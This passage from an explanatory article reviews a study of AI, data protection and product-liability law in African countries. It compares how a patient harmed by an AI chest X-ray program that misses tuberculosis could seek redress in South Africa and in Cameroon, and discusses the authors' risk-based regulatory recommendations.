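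The nine laws differ in ways that matter to anyone pooling health data across borders. In Rwanda, people can ask an organisation to stop using their data if its use is likely to cause them "loss, sadness or anxiety", and can name an heir to the data. Kenya requires organisations to build privacy into their systems from the start. Botswana had passed its Act in 2018 but had not yet set up the commission meant to enforce it. The authors would like countries to exchange more data and build AI capacity together, but cooperation has been slow. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it did not reach the 15 ratifications it needed to come into force until May 2023.

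National laws have changed faster since then. Nigeria passed a full Data Protection Act in June 2023. Townsend and colleagues had already counted it among the countries with a data protection law because of a 2019 regulation. Malawi and Cameroon passed data protection laws in 2024, so at least 11 of the 12 countries now have one.

#### A missed diagnosis in South Africa and Cameroon

Eleven of the 12 countries impose strict liability for defective products. In Cameroon, a claimant must prove fault. For example, suppose a clinic uses an AI program to read chest X-rays. The program misses a patient's TB, and the patient suffers permanent lung damage before anyone finds the mistake.

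In South Africa, the patient can sue under the Consumer Protection Act, which explicitly treats software as goods. Townsend and colleagues think "supplier" in the Act is broad enough to include the developer, the clinic and the doctor. The patient must prove that a defect in the program caused the injury and, according to Bottomley and Thaldar, the Supreme Court of Appeal also requires the defect to be material. The clinic and the doctor have a complete defence if nobody could reasonably have expected them to discover the defect. They will often be able to show this when the program is opaque, and the patient is then left with a claim against the developer, who may be in another country.

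In Cameroon, the same patient has to show that somebody was negligent. The doctor can reply that a reasonable colleague would have trusted the program too. The patient would need evidence of careless design or testing to win against the developer, and the developer holds most of that evidence. The patient gets nothing if everyone took reasonable care, even if the program was plainly defective.

The South African patient is therefore better off where there was a defect but no negligence. This advantage is limited, because a missed case does not by itself prove a defect. Even a good program misses some cases, as good radiologists do. The patient would probably need expert evidence that the program performed worse than people were entitled to expect, and Bottomley and Thaldar predict that proving this will be a considerable burden.

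The figure of 11 countries also overstates how many patients strict liability would help. Only South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe explicitly include software in their definitions of goods. Malawi's Act covers only tangible goods, so a patient harmed by software could not use it. Most of the other definitions are vague enough that a court could decide either way. Unlike the others, Rwanda also makes the regulator that approved a defective product strictly liable.

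Townsend and colleagues think it may be prudent to examine existing forms of liability before creating new law. This is more cautious than the 2022 proposal to replace litigation, although four people, including Meshandren Naidoo, co-wrote both papers.

#### Risk, rights and innovation

Townsend and colleagues recommend that future AI law be "risk-based, rights-preserving, agile, adaptive, and innovation-supportive". Developers and users of riskier systems should have more duties, and some uses might be banned altogether. Here they cite the European Union's proposals against manipulative AI and social scoring. They want the rules to protect privacy, transparency and people's control over their own lives, because AI systems can be opaque, depend heavily on data and act with some independence. They would combine binding law with softer guidance and require audits. They also want African views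 to shape international standards, so that African countries do not simply adopt rules written elsewhere.

These aims can conflict, and the authors do not say which should take priority. The conflict is clearest with health data. Strict limits on sharing protect patients' privacy but leave developers with fewer African records to train on, and the authors warn that unrepresentative data make bias worse. The recommendation offers regulators little help in deciding how much privacy to give up for more accurate diagnoses. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but it does not bind member states, so national governments still have to make these choices.

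The authors also mention longer-term risks from AI, which they describe as large in scale, serious and often hard to predict. They cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's work on "algorithmic black swans" and ask for more research on such risks as part of any African approach to regulation. They do not name specific risks or rules that might reduce them.
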